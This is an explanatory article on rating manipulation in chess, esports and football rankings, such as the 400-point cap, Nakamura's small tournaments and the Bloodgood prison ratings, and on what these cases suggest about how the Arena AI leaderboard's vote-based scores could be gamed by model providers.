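# Rating manipulation in chess, esports and sports, and what it shows about AI leaderboards built on head-to-head votes

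## How do game ratings and AI leaderboards turn results into a ranking?

Rating manipulation is any attempt to change a competitor's rating other than by playing better. Competitors in chess, video games and sports have done it for decades, because a rating can decide which tournaments a player may enter, whom they face there and who gets paid invitations. Companies that build AI models now compete on similar ratings. On Arena, the largest AI leaderboard based on public votes, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. Arena then fits a statistical model to millions of these votes to give each AI model a score. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that consumers, investors and AI companies treat these scores as a credible signal of quality. A high rank is therefore worth money, which gives companies a motive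 to reach one without building a better model. Whether the tricks known from games also work on Arena depends on how each kind of ranking is calculated and how closely a vote resembles a game.

### The Elo rating

*The origin and accuracy of ELO rating* (Levanzov, 2026) starts with the example of ten chess players in one room, who don't need ratings because they can play one another until the order is clear. Ratings become useful when most pairs of competitors have never met and someone wants to know who would probably win. In the 1950s Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, developed a system that gives each player a number for this purpose. The United States Chess Federation adopted it in 1960, and FIDE, the international federation, did so in 1970.

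The system needs two formulas. One turns a difference in rating into an expected score, which is the share of the points a player should take if a win counts 1 and a draw one half. For player A, with rating R_A, against player B, with rating R_B, it is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. Every 400-point difference multiplies the ratio of their expected scores by ten, so a player who is 400 points ahead should score ten points for each one the opponent scores, or about 91% of the total. Elo assumed that a player's form varies from game to game along a normal curve. Later results fitted a logistic curve better, and the formula above uses that curve.

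The other formula moves the rating after the game:

R_A' = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

Here S_A is A's actual score, and K, the K-factor, is the most points a rating can move after one game. Federations set K high for newcomers, and often for juniors, so their ratings can quickly catch up with their skill. They set it low for established players.

Suppose that A has 1600 points, B has 1500 and K is 20. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is 0.562, so A's expected score is 1/1.562, or 0.64. A gains 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 points for a win, and loses 2.8 for a draw and 12.8 for a loss. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction if both have the same K. If A wins 64 of 100 games against B and loses the other 36, the changes cancel out, because the wins add about 461 points and the losses subtract about 461. A rating rises only while results exceed the expected score.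 Anyone who wants a higher rating without more skill must therefore find games in which the expected score is too low, or tamper with the results.

Only the difference between two ratings enters the formula. If a federation added 1,000 points to every rating on its list, no prediction would change, and the American choice of 1500 for an average club player was arbitrary. A rating has a meaning only within its rating pool, the set of competitors whom games against one another link together. Levanzov pictures the players as points in a network, with a line between any two who have recently met. Two strangers can still compare ratings through a chain of common opponents, but the comparison weakens as the chain gets longer. Juniors in Kazakhstan and Australia, to take Levanzov's examples, rarely play abroad and mostly pass the same points back and forth, so a whole group can improve while its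 ratings stay put. At world junior championships these players often turn out to be underrated. (Even in a well-connected pool the scale may drift over the years.)

An Elo rating does not show how much evidence lies behind it, so a newcomer with ten games and a veteran with a thousand may both be rated 1500. Glicko, which the statistician Mark Glickman devised in the 1990s, adds a rating deviation that measures each rating's uncertainty. For a player with a rating of 1500 and a deviation of 50, the true strength lies between about 1400 and 1600 with 95% confidence. The deviation shrinks as the player completes games and grows during a long absence. While it is large, each result changes the player's own rating more and the opponent's rating less. Levanzov describes this as a higher K-factor for returning players. A new account under Glicko can rise or fall by hundreds of points within a few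 games.

### What happens in a battle on Arena

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, within the research group LMSYS. It later became a separate company, according to *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's description of its ranking software. The company was called LMArena until January 2026, and it earns money by selling evaluations, including to developers of the models it ranks. Its main table, for text chat, covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on 22 November 2026, according to Arena (2026). Separate tables rank models on other tasks, such as building websites, searching the web and making images.

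A battle is one comparison on the site. The user types a question or request on any subject, and Arena draws two models and shows their answers side by side, without names. The names appear only after the user votes for the better answer or calls a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote cast after the names appear doesn't affect the ranking. If the user continues the conversation, Arena draws a new pair of models for the next turn. Users can also choose two models by name and compare them, but those votes don't count toward the ranking either.

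Some votes now come from chats that began with a single model. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of these chats into battles between two random models, and since May it has counted the resulting votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that users favoured the answer on the left, as well as models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

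Under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena adds a new model to the table only after the model's score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more.

### From votes to scores

Arena does not update its scores vote by vote, as a chess federation does game by game. It takes all the votes together and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them, a formula that statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. Each AI model has one strength, s, and the chance that A wins a vote against B is

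P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

Dividing the top and bottom of this fraction by e^(s_A) gives 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)), which is Elo's expected score in different units. One unit of s equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. Arena converts the strengths to the Elo scale, so its scores look like chess ratings and many people call them Elo scores.

Nobody observes the strengths; Arena has only the votes. It finds the strengths by maximum likelihood, which means that it chooses the values under which the votes that users really cast would have been most probable. If v_ij stands for the number of votes for model i over model j, the fit looks for the strengths that make

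the sum, over all pairs, of v_ij × log P(i beats j)

as large as possible. Since adding the same amount to every strength leaves all the probabilities as they were, the fit needs an extra condition to fix the zero point. Hays and colleagues suggest making the strengths add up to zero.

An invented example shows how the fit handles results that don't quite agree. Model A wins 64 of 100 votes against model B. With no other data, the fit puts them 100 points apart, as Elo's formula would. Then a third model, C, loses 64 of 100 votes to B but only 60 of 100 to A. No three strengths can reproduce all these results, because two 100-point gaps would imply that A wins 76 of 100 votes against C. The fit instead makes each model's predicted total of wins equal its actual total. This puts A 57 points above B and B 57 points above C, so A's lead over B has shrunk from 100 points even though no vote between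 them has changed.

So a model's score on Arena depends partly on votes in battles where it did not appear. The Borda count, an old voting rule, has a very similar property.

### Why Arena counts old votes in full

Elo's update gives the latest games more weight. If two chess players are both rated 1500 and K is 20, the winner of their first game rises to 1510. If that player then loses the second game, they drop 10.6 points, because the formula now rates them as the favourite. They finish at 1499.4, behind the more recent winner at 1500.6, although each has won once. Over thousands of results the effect can be large. bryanyzhu, in *Blog posts*, describes a demonstration on Arena's data in which replaying the battles in reverse order changed the models' ratings substantially.

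This is an advantage when rating people. Players improve, age and lose form, so last month's games describe them better than games from ten years ago. A finished AI model does not learn from its battles, so a vote from January should be as good evidence about it as one from November. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, note that Arena's use of Bradley–Terry in place of Elo fits the assumption that models are static.

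The assumption needs some enforcement, since a company could put a different model behind the same name. A company that wants a score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the version on Arena is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. A fit to several years of votes also treats the public's taste and questions as constant, which no rule can enforce.

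Because Arena fits all the votes at once, it can later change which ones count. When it began counting votes from converted chats in May 2026, it also began to add those from the previous two months. In July it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, on four leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards. A chess federation that discovers a fixed game from two years ago has a harder job, because the result has affected every later rating of both players and of everyone they have played since.

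### Intervals, ranks and ties

A score based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck, so Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval with each score. If it collected the votes afresh many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true score. More votes make the interval narrower. In the table that Arena published in mid-November 2026, the leader had 4,273 votes and a score of 1526 ± 10. The model in sixth place had almost twenty times as many votes (84,375), and its score of 1503 ± 3 had a margin about a third as large.

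The interval accounts only for chance. It is calculated as if all the votes were honest judgements of the same kind. If a group of users voted for one model regardless of its answers, the model's score would rise and the interval would move up with it without widening. The interval might even narrow, because there would be more votes.

Arena derives two kinds of rank from these numbers. The raw rank is simply the model's position in order of score, with no ties. The rank spread is the range of positions that the intervals allow, and Arena defines its two ends for a model M as follows:

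- The best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose lower endpoint is above M's upper endpoint.
- The worst possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose upper endpoint is above M's lower endpoint.

The leader in mid-November had an interval from 1516 to 1536. No other model's interval lay entirely above 1536, so its best rank was first. Two other models had intervals that reached above 1516, so its worst rank was third. The model in twelfth place scored 1494, with an interval from 1490 to 1498. Six models had intervals entirely above that one, and twenty other models had upper endpoints above 1490, so its rank ranged from 7th to 21st.

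Under Arena's rule, two models tie if their spreads overlap. These ties do not produce a clear order. The third-place model had a spread from 1st to 8th, so it tied with both the leader and the twelfth-place model, but those two did not tie with each other.

Publicity tends to follow the raw rank. On 23 November 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology news site's weekly digest of Arena's tables, ran a headline about the arrival of Google's Gemini 4 Neon in third place. Its score was 1513 ± 9, from 5,555 votes, and the model just below it, Meta's Muse Wonder, had 1511 ± 6. The digest warns readers to treat scores within the margin of error as tied, but a headline has room for only one number, so a company that hopes to be in the headline will care about its raw rank.

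### How close the top is

In the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the text leaderboard with 1507 points, according to IT之家, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was twelfth with 1489. The 18-point gap gives Claude Fable 5 an expected score of 0.526, so in 1,000 battles against Kimi K3 it should win about 526 and lose about 474.

The gap had grown by 22 November, after Google's new Gemini 4 models had taken the top places. First place then had 1527 points and twelfth had 1498, for an expected score of 0.54. The same formula puts these gaps next to some larger ones:

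| Gap in points | Where it occurs | Expected score of the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Seventh and tenth place on Arena, 22 November 2026 | 0.503 |
| 18 | First and twelfth place, early September 2026 | 0.526 |
| 29 | First and twelfth place, 22 November 2026 | 0.542 |
| 100 | The chess players with 1600 and 1500 points | 0.640 |
| 222 | First place and Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model, 22 November 2026 | 0.782 |
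| 400 | The difference that makes the ratio ten to one | 0.909 |

Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model, stood hundreds of places below the leader but should still win more than one vote in five against it. Many requests on a chat site are easy enough for a weak model to answer well, and some voters will prefer the shorter or plainer answer whichever model wrote it. Hays and colleagues found similarly close results in the spring of 2026, when the top-ranked model won 58% of its battles against the twentieth.

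The small gaps matter more for manipulation. A model rated equal to its rivals would need only three or four extra votes in every hundred, for any reason, to gain as many points as separated first place from twelfth in either month. Reversing the order of two chess players 100 points apart would take a far larger distortion.

### Where a vote differs from a game

Players and an arbiter can check the result of a chess game against the rules, but a battle on Arena is decided by a voter's opinion. The voter may be careless, like a friendly tone, or want one company to win, and nobody can prove from the two answers that the vote was false. Users may cast as many votes as they like. A chess player who throws a game loses rating points, but a dishonest voter has no rating to lose.

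Competitors in many games have some say in whom they meet, even if only by choosing which events to enter. On Arena, the platform picks the pairings. At least one of the two models in every battle must be publicly available, and in at least a fifth of battles both must be. Arena draws public models roughly evenly, with extra battles for new models and those near the top, and reweights the votes when it calculates scores so that an uneven draw does not bias them. Because voters can't choose the pairings, it is harder for them to promote a favourite model. If 100 models were in rotation and the draw were perfectly even, a given model would appear in one battle in fifty. Users do choose the questions, however, and some questions suit some models better than others.

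The owner of an AI model can enter it on a leaderboard under any number of labels, while a chess player can enter a tournament only once. Hays and colleagues call these duplicates clones and assume that the platform cannot tell whether two entries are the same model. Each entry collects its own votes, so luck affects each one separately. Openly declared variants are already common in the table. On 22 November, Claude Opus 4.6 was in seventh place with its "High" setting and in thirteenth without it, seven points lower.

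A chess federation keeps one rating per person, and a ban or a bad year stays on that person's record. A provider, the company or group that enters a model, can have many ratings at once. Anthropic held eight of the top fifteen places on 22 November. Arena's rules also allow every provider to test several unreleased versions of a model under code names before releasing one. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each version, unless the provider withdraws it sooner, and reports the result privately to the provider. When a tested version is released, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Versions the provider does not release never appear in the public table.

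## How do players raise a rating by choosing when, where and whom to play?

Players can gain rating points from honest games without getting any better by choosing those in which the rating system sets their expected score too low. They can also protect their rating by not playing when they have more points to lose than to gain. Leading chess players have considerable freedom to do both, and for some years a FIDE rule made games of the first kind easy to find.

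### The 400-point rule

Under the 400-point rule, FIDE treats any rating difference above 400 points as 400. A player rated 2800 therefore has the same expected score against an opponent rated 2000 as against one rated 2400. *What's Wrong With the Elo System?* (Sonas, 2020) traces the rule to an earlier 350-point limit. FIDE introduced that limit to attract grandmasters to open tournaments, which anyone can enter. Without a limit, a grandmaster gains almost no points for beating amateurs in the early rounds but loses many for a single upset.

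FIDE takes expected scores from a table based on Elo's original normal curve, so they differ slightly from those the logistic formula gives. For a 400-point gap, the table gives the higher-rated player an expected score of 0.92. FIDE (2023) sets K at 10 for anyone whose published rating has ever reached 2400, so with the gap capped at 400 points, such a player gains 10 × (1 − 0.92) = 0.8 points for a win. Without the cap, the logistic formula gives an expected score of 0.99 for an 800-point gap, and a win would add about 0.1 points. FIDE's table rounds the expected score to 1.00 for every gap above 735 points, so an uncapped win across such a gap would add nothing.

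| Result of a 2800 player against a 2000 player, K = 10 | With the cap (expected score 0.92) | Without it, by the formula (0.99) | Without it, by FIDE's table (1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | +0.8 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Draw | −4.2 | −4.9 | −5.0 |
| Loss | −9.2 | −9.9 | −10.0 |
| 40 wins in a row | +32 | +4 | 0 |

In September 2025, 32 points was exactly the distance between the first and second players in the world.

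Under the cap, a player must score 92% to break even. Over n games in which the player takes a share p of the points, the rating changes by 10 × n × (p − 0.92), so a draw cancels the gain from about five wins, and a loss cancels the gain from between eleven and twelve. Strong grandmasters score higher than 92% against amateurs. Sonas told Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, that players rated between 2600 and 2799 scored 192 points in 199 games against opponents below 2000 from January 2022 to April 2023. That is 96.5%, and a player who matches this average gains about 0.45 rating points per game.

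Weak opponents are a bad choice for most other players. In his 2020 article, Sonas used FIDE's results from 2017 to 2019 to work out which tournament would best suit a club player rated 1950 with a K-factor of 20. In 22,150 games between players in the 1900s and players in the 1400s, the stronger side scored 86.6%, compared with the 92% in the table. The club player would lose about 11 points on average over ten such games. He would gain about 9 from ten games against opponents about 200 points stronger, because the weaker side scores more than the table predicts at that gap. Players at his level gained from the cap only against opponents 800 or 900 points weaker, against whom they scored 96% or 97%. Sonas found the same pattern across the whole rating list, though it was less pronounced at the top.

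### Nakamura's small tournaments

The best-known use of the cap was a by-product of Hikaru Nakamura's attempt to qualify for the 2026 Candidates Tournament, an eight-player event whose winner challenges the world champion. Nakamura, an American grandmaster, was second in the world in 2025. One of the eight places went to the player with the highest average rating over the six monthly lists from August 2025 to January 2026. To be eligible, the player also needed at least 40 rated games at the slow, "classical" time limit on the lists from February 2025 onwards. Nakamura's rating was high enough, since nobody expected the leader, Magnus Carlsen, to take part, but Nakamura had played only 18 games. The Chess.com news article *Nakamura Wins Louisiana State Championship, Edges Closer To Candidates* (2025) reports that he said in the spring he would "find some Mickey Mouse tournaments and get to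 40 games".

He found four:

| Event in 2025 | Score | Rated games | Rating change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana State Championship, 30 August to 1 September | 7/7 | 6 | +4.8 |
| Iowa Open, 5 to 7 September | 5/5 | 5 | +4.0 |
| Maritime Open, Canada, 11 to 13 October | 5.5/6 | 6 | −3.4 |
| Washington Dulles Open, 7 to 9 November | 4.5/5 | 5 | |

The first round in Louisiana did not count towards Nakamura's rating because its time limit was too short for a player of his strength. His other 11 wins in the first two events earned him 0.8 points each and lifted him from 2807 to 2816, equalling the career high he had set ten years earlier. All his opponents were rated more than 400 points below him. After Louisiana, Chess.com calculated that 34 more such wins would bring him level with Carlsen.

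FIDE announced on 29 September that the cap would no longer apply to the roughly 70 players rated 2650 or above, and the change took effect two days later. Emil Sutovsky, FIDE's chief executive, wrote "No more farming"; players use "farming" to mean collecting points from weak opponents. *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025) reports Sutovsky as saying that Nakamura's games prompted the change, but that FIDE then found at least five other players above 2650 who regularly entered events full of very low-rated opponents in 2024 and 2025.

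The new rule had an immediate effect. Nakamura won the Maritime Open with five wins and a draw, but he lost 3.4 rating points, according to *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025). Under the old rule, the same score would have left his rating roughly unchanged.

FIDE had been adjusting this rule for years. In 2022 it limited the cap to one game per tournament, and in March 2024 it removed that limit as part of a wider recalibration of ratings, as ChessBase reported. For rapid and blitz chess, which have shorter time limits, it decided in December 2024 not to rate top players' games against opponents whose ratings differed from theirs by 600 points or more. According to Sutovsky's *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025), FIDE then forgot to apply the decision until the argument over Nakamura.

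Under the new threshold, two players with identical results can move 10 rating points apart because one starts at 2649 and the other at 2650. A typical grandmaster score against amateurs, 12.5 points in 13 games, gains about 5 rating points with the cap and loses about 5 without it. Sonas did not object strongly to the change, but told Friedel that a cap at 500 or 600 points might have been better. The expected score would then be 96% or 98%, close to what grandmasters achieve, and a perfect result would still gain rating points. The English grandmaster David Howell was more critical, arguing that FIDE was punishing players who make their living in opens for one man's choices. He said that a minimum average rating for the opponents of anyone seeking a Candidates place would have solved the problem.

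### Events arranged for one player

Nakamura entered existing tournaments, whereas the Chinese Chess Association arranged new games for Ding Liren in 2022. Ding was then ranked third in the world but had played only four rated games since the previous June. China's pandemic travel restrictions had kept him out of the main qualifying events for that year's Candidates Tournament, which reserved no place for the highest-rated player. On 21 March, FIDE's ethics commission banned Sergey Karjakin, one of the qualifiers, for six months. The regulations gave a vacant place to the highest-rated player on the May list who had played at least 30 rated games over the preceding year, so Ding needed another 26 in little more than a month.

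The association arranged 28 games for Ding Liren: 12 in a four-player event in Hangzhou, six in a match against Wei Yi and ten in a qualifier for the Asian Games, according to Chessdom's *Ding Liren finishes the quest to be eligible for Candidates Tournament* (2022). Ding won 13, drew 15 and lost none. In Hangzhou he played three opponents four times each, all rated more than 200 points below him. He scored 10.5 out of 12, about one point above his expected score, and gained 9.8 rating points. The three opponents drew every game they played against one another (ChessBase, 2022).

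FIDE's *May rating list* (2022) shows that Ding gained only 7 points over the whole month, so he must have lost nearly 3 in the 16 games after Hangzhou. He didn't need the points, because he was already 20 ahead of the next eligible player when the games began, according to *Ding Liren Back To World #2* (Doggers, 2022). He needed to play enough games, against opponents who were unlikely to erase that lead. FIDE rated all three events and gave him Karjakin's place on 6 May. He finished second in the Candidates and became world champion the following year, after Carlsen declined to defend the title.

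Alireza Firouzja, a French grandmaster, had the opposite problem in December 2023, with enough games but too few points. For the 2024 Candidates, FIDE had switched from a rating averaged over the year to the single list of 1 January 2024, and Firouzja had just fallen behind the American Wesley So. His club in Chartres arranged two-game matches against three grandmasters with an average rating of 2497, about 250 points below his own. The 400-point rule did not affect these games. Firouzja had to beat his expected score by enough to overtake So, who was only a few points ahead, and that meant winning all six.

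On 18 December, the day the matches began, FIDE announced that it might refuse to rate them, as its regulations allow. The US Chess Federation asked it to refuse. Firouzja won the first five games, which put him ahead of So, and could have stopped there. He played the sixth, drew from a losing position and fell behind again. Some critics, including So, suspected Firouzja's opponents of losing on purpose, which would be a different offence from choosing whom to play.

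Firouzja then withdrew from the World Rapid and Blitz Championships, which had a million dollars in prizes, and entered an open in Rouen where first prize was €700. He won all seven games between 26 and 29 December and gained 8.3 points. Little of the gain came from beating amateurs, because the cap still applied only once per tournament. A win over a player rated 1686 earned him 0.8 points, and a win over one rated 1858 earned him nothing. His win over the former title challenger Gata Kamsky, who was rated 129 points below him, was worth 3.3 points by FIDE's table.

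FIDE rated Firouzja's games at the Rouen Open but not his matches in Chartres, as Crowther (2023) noted in *15th Rouen Open 2023* when the new ratings appeared. It did rate a fourth Chartres match, in which Firouzja did not play. Firouzja took the Candidates place by a couple of points. In a filmed conversation that McGourty describes in *Firouzja Overtakes Wesley So To Grab Candidates Rating Spot*, FIDE's president, Arkady Dvorkovich, said one reason for the different treatment was that the organisers had first registered the Chartres matches as a Swiss tournament, in which players with similar scores meet, and later as two-player events. The Rouen Open had been on the calendar since early November.

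The affair also led to a rule that organisers must register a tournament 30 days in advance, instead of three, if any player is rated above 2700. This makes it harder to build an event around a player who discovers in December that he is a few points short. The rule doesn't restrict late entries to established opens, so Nakamura could enter the Louisiana championship one day before it started. FIDE enforced the rule in March 2026, when it removed a match involving Karjakin from the ratings because the organisers had missed the deadline. Without those games, he became inactive on the rating list.

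### Keeping a rating by not playing

Entering a weak tournament is risky for a strong player. Leinier Dominguez, who was one point behind So in the same race, entered an open in Spain in December 2023, lost rating points and withdrew halfway. A player who is leading can avoid this risk by not playing.

Suppose a player leads a rival by 8 points, has a K-factor of 10 and is considering ten games in one month against opponents with the same rating. The player expects to draw half of them, win a quarter and lose a quarter. On average the player's rating will not change, but there is a 25% chance that it will fall by 10 points or more, which would put the rival ahead. A gain of the same size would not help, because the player is already first. The incentive not to play is stronger for a player whose rating is too high after a lucky run, since that player should expect to lose points.

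Anish Giri, a Dutch grandmaster, was leading the race for the place in the 2020 Candidates Tournament awarded by rating. He dropped out of the FIDE Grand Swiss, one of the strongest tournaments of the year, to protect his position, and he qualified.

The card game *Magic: The Gathering* had the same problem on a larger scale. Its publisher, Wizards of the Coast, used Elo ratings to award invitations to important tournaments. Players whose ratings were high enough stopped entering events until the invitations had gone out. This hurt the tournaments and the publisher, whose customers buy cards in order to play. In 2011 the publisher replaced Elo with Planeswalker Points, which players earned by taking part and by winning, and could not lose in later matches. Players no longer had a reason to sit out, but this kind of total rewards having more free time to play as well as skill.

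FIDE kept Elo and added activity requirements. In general, a player becomes inactive only after a full year without a rated game, but for the Candidates FIDE required 30 games in 2022 and 40 in 2025. These minimums stopped players from qualifying on an old rating, but they didn't restrict the strength of opponents, so 22 games against amateurs counted as much toward the minimum as 22 against the world's best. Nakamura's tour and Ding's month of chess were both responses to activity requirements.

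Sutovsky has also raised the idea of rating decay, in which an idle player would gradually lose points. This would discourage waiting, but it would also lower the ratings of people who are ill or have no tournaments to enter, and those ratings would understate their strength when they returned.

### National teams and friendlies

In chess, an idle player at least forgoes the chance to gain points. The formula that FIFA, the governing body of football, used for national teams from 2006 to 2018 could make a team worse off for winning. Each match earned points according to this product:

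points = result × importance × strength of the opponent × strength of the confederations

The result counted 3 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a defeat. Importance was 1 for a friendly, 2.5 for a World Cup qualifier and 4 for a match at the World Cup. The opponent's strength was 200 for the top team and, for most others, 200 minus their ranking. The continent factor was at or near 1 for the strongest continents. FIFA then averaged a team's match points within each of the last four years and gave the most recent year the most weight.

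The problem was that the formula averaged points over matches, so a win worth less than a team's average lowered that average. For example, if a team had averaged 900 points over eight matches in the past year and then beat the 20th-ranked team in a friendly, the win would earn 3 × 1 × 180 = 540 points, with the confederation factor left at 1. The team's average for the year would drop from 900 to (7,200 + 540) / 9 = 860. Since no friendly could earn more than 600 points, any team with a higher average would lower it by playing one, whatever the score.

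Poland took advantage of this before the 2018 World Cup. It played only one friendly, a 1–1 draw with Slovenia, between the 2016 European Championship and the October 2017 ranking, which FIFA used to seed the World Cup draw. Poland ranked sixth and went into the top group of seeds, while Spain, ranked eighth, went into the second. Poland had also won its qualifying group, so avoiding friendlies only partly explains its ranking. At the tournament, it finished last in its first-round group.

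In *How to Improve a Team's Position in the FIFA Ranking?* (2016), Jan Lasek and colleagues treated a team's choice of future matches as an optimisation problem and used simulations to show how that choice could improve its position. They also compared FIFA's method with Elo ratings, which others had adapted to football long before.

FIFA adopted a version of Elo in 2018. A team's points now change by

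I × (W − W_e), where W_e = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/600))

W is the result, W_e the expected score and d the team's lead in points over its opponent. I works like the K-factor and ranges from 5 for a friendly outside the official international dates to 60 for the last rounds of the World Cup. The formula adds to a running total instead of averaging, so a win can no longer lower a rating. A team 300 points ahead of its opponent in a friendly on an official date gains 2.4 points for a win, and loses 2.6 for a draw and 7.6 for a defeat. Not playing is still the safest way to protect a narrow lead before a tournament draw, but a favourite that plays now has a fair chance of gaining points, and friendlies change the total very little.

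### The case for the players

Many chess players blamed FIDE. During the Chartres matches, the Dutch grandmaster Jorden van Foreest wrote "Blame the system, not the player" in a post that *Firouzja Falls At Final Candidates Hurdle, Wins Only 5.5/6, Drops Below So* (2023) reproduces. The arbiter Chris Bird pointed out that FIDE regularly rated events of this kind and that nobody would have noticed this one a few months earlier. ChessBase (2023) judged that the organisers had broken no rule, although Dvorkovich's complaint about the registration suggests that they had at least been careless with the paperwork. In the same month, organisers in Chennai openly set up a strong new tournament to help two Indian players qualify by another route, and FIDE allowed it.

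Ding has the best excuse, because travel restrictions had closed the ordinary routes to him, he already had the rating, and his later results removed any doubt that he belonged in the tournament. Nakamura could have entered the Grand Swiss or the World Cup and decided not to. But he did everything in public, even streaming his games live, and the 9 points he gained made no difference to a race he was already winning. Carlsen called the plan "shameless" in September 2025 but said it was probably the right thing to do. By December he was arguing that the fault lay in making such a strong player enter these tournaments at all. Sutovsky replied that it was reasonable to ask a professional to play chess, but Firstpost's *FIDE plans to remove ratings pathway after Carlsen's comment on Nakamura* (2025) also quotes him calling the requirement "too modest, easy to game. Our fault."

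Le360 reported that in July 2026 FIDE abolished the qualifying place awarded by rating, starting with the 2028 Candidates. All eight players will qualify through results in FIDE's main tournaments and season-long competitions. Ratings can still bring invitations and prestige, but a two-point lead on one particular list can no longer qualify a player for the Candidates.

### Control over the schedule

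These methods work only for competitors who control at least part of their schedule. Nakamura chose his tournaments, though the organisers' pairings decided his opponents. Firouzja's club and Ding's federation picked both the opponents and the dates. National teams had no say over their qualifiers but full control over their friendlies, so Poland skipped friendlies. In a league that assigns every opponent and date, competitors can't seek out games where the expected score is wrong or stop playing while ahead, even if the rating formula has the same flaws.

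## How do arranged results and borrowed accounts produce false ratings?

Nakamura's opponents in Louisiana were trying to beat him, and everyone knew who was playing. Other players have raised their ratings by fixing results in advance, reporting tournaments that never took place, or letting someone stronger play under their name. Such a rating rarely lasts in a large pool, because its owner soon loses points to honest opponents, but it can last for years in a small group that seldom plays anyone else.

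### How points enter a closed pool

A game between two players with the same K-factor adds no points to the pool. New points enter with new players, because a federation has to give each newcomer a provisional rating, based on few games. If the newcomer loses points and then quits, the opponents who won those points keep them.

In the mid-1990s the United States Chess Federation (USCF) calculated a newcomer's provisional rating by averaging a score from each game. A win counted as the opponent's rating plus 400, and a loss as the opponent's rating minus 400. This gave a tolerable first estimate in an open tournament with varied opponents. But a newcomer who played only one opponent and lost every game was rated 400 points below that opponent, even if the true gap was far larger.

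Suppose A is the strongest player in an isolated club, with a rating of 1900 and a K-factor of 20. A newcomer who barely knows the moves joins, loses eleven games to A and quits. The newcomer's rating stays 400 points below A's, so A's expected score is 10/11 and each win adds 20 × 1/11, or about 1.8 points, for a total of 20. The next newcomer is rated 400 points below A's new rating, so eleven more wins add another 20. After 40 newcomers and 440 games, A has reached 2700. The last newcomer leaves with about 2300, a master's rating in the United States, without having won a game. If the federation had started every newcomer at 1500 instead, the gap would have widened as A rose, and the same 440 wins would have taken A only to about 2200.

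The rating in this example is wrong only because no one in the club plays outsiders. A is better than the beginners, and nobody loses on purpose.

### Claude Bloodgood

Something close to this happened in a Virginia prison. Claude Bloodgood, who was serving a life sentence for murdering his mother, had once been the rating statistician of the state's chess federation, and he organised the prison's tournaments. His rating was 1873 in the late 1970s, according to Grinberg, in *Killer Bloodgood*, and then rated chess at the prison apparently stopped for about 16 years. It resumed in early 1994. Over the next five years Bloodgood played 3,174 rated games in 699 prison tournaments, or about 53 games a month, and by the end of 1996 his rating was 2712. (Part of the rise has no explanation, since the federation's list for 1993 already gave him 2386 although it had no record of any games in between.)

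His player page on Chessgames.com, *Claude Frizzel Bloodgood*, ranks him second in the country in 1996, behind Gata Kamsky. A commenter there recalled that the magazine *Inside Chess* had ranked him twelfth or thirteenth. Either position could have brought an invitation to the US Championship. In February 1996 the federation's board had confirmed that it would invite players based on the average of their current rating and their peak rating over the past year. The minutes of that meeting, USCF (1996), list a minimum of ten rated games but no condition on where or against whom a player earned the rating.

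Bloodgood was nowhere near that strong. Some of the prison tournaments admitted outside players, and the ones Grinberg knew thought Bloodgood played like a 1700. He won three games and lost nine in a national correspondence championship that began in 2000, though he was near the end of his life and died before finishing it.

His opponents' ratings must have been inflated too. The Chessgames.com page reports that he won just over 91% of his prison games. If draws added little to that figure, it is about the score expected of a player rated 400 points above his opponents, so he could hold a rating around 2700 only if theirs averaged around 2300. Grinberg does mention several other inmates with master ratings.

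People still dispute whether Bloodgood planned it. His accusers alleged that he got inmates to lose on purpose to new arrivals, which raised the new arrivals' ratings sharply, and then beat the new arrivals himself. He knew the rating formula well, ran the events, and could have bribed or pressured his fellow prisoners. Bloodgood denied it, saying that he had played in the only tournaments open to him and won because he was the best player there. A publisher's synopsis of his book *The Tactical Grob*, on Blackwell's page for the book, defends him on the grounds that the Virginia prison system had too many players for such crude manipulation to work, his games were legitimate, and the rating system was at fault.

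Bloodgood's rating can't show whether his games were rigged, because honest games against beginners would have produced much the same rating under the formula. Before his rating peaked, he reportedly wrote to the federation to warn that closed pools inflate ratings. If he did, the letter makes it less likely that he was secretly committing fraud, but it also means he knew his games were inflating his rating and kept playing them.

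The federation did not invite him. Lieberman (1996) reported in *USCF Policy Board and Board of Delegates Meetings* that the federation, at its August 1996 meetings, barred prison members' ratings from counting for invitations or for its lists of the top 50 players. The board also decided that a newcomer should no longer gain points from a loss, which could happen under the old formula when the opponent had a much higher rating. It also let the executive director revise any player's rating on the Ratings Committee's recommendation. In the agenda for the delegates' meeting (USCF, 1996), that committee had also proposed treating a prison member's rating as if it rested on a single game once the player took out a regular membership, so the player's first games outside prison would have replaced most of the old rating.

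### Opponents who could not lose points

Besides Bloodgood, the federation had a problem that year with rating floors, levels below which an established player's rating could not drop. When someone beat a player who was already at the floor, the winner gained points and the loser lost none, so the total number of points rose. In February, board members discussed a growing number of matches and "private" round robins that used such players as sources of points for a particular person. With a K-factor of 20, a player who beats someone 200 points weaker gains 4.8 points, and a loser at the floor can keep supplying points without dropping.

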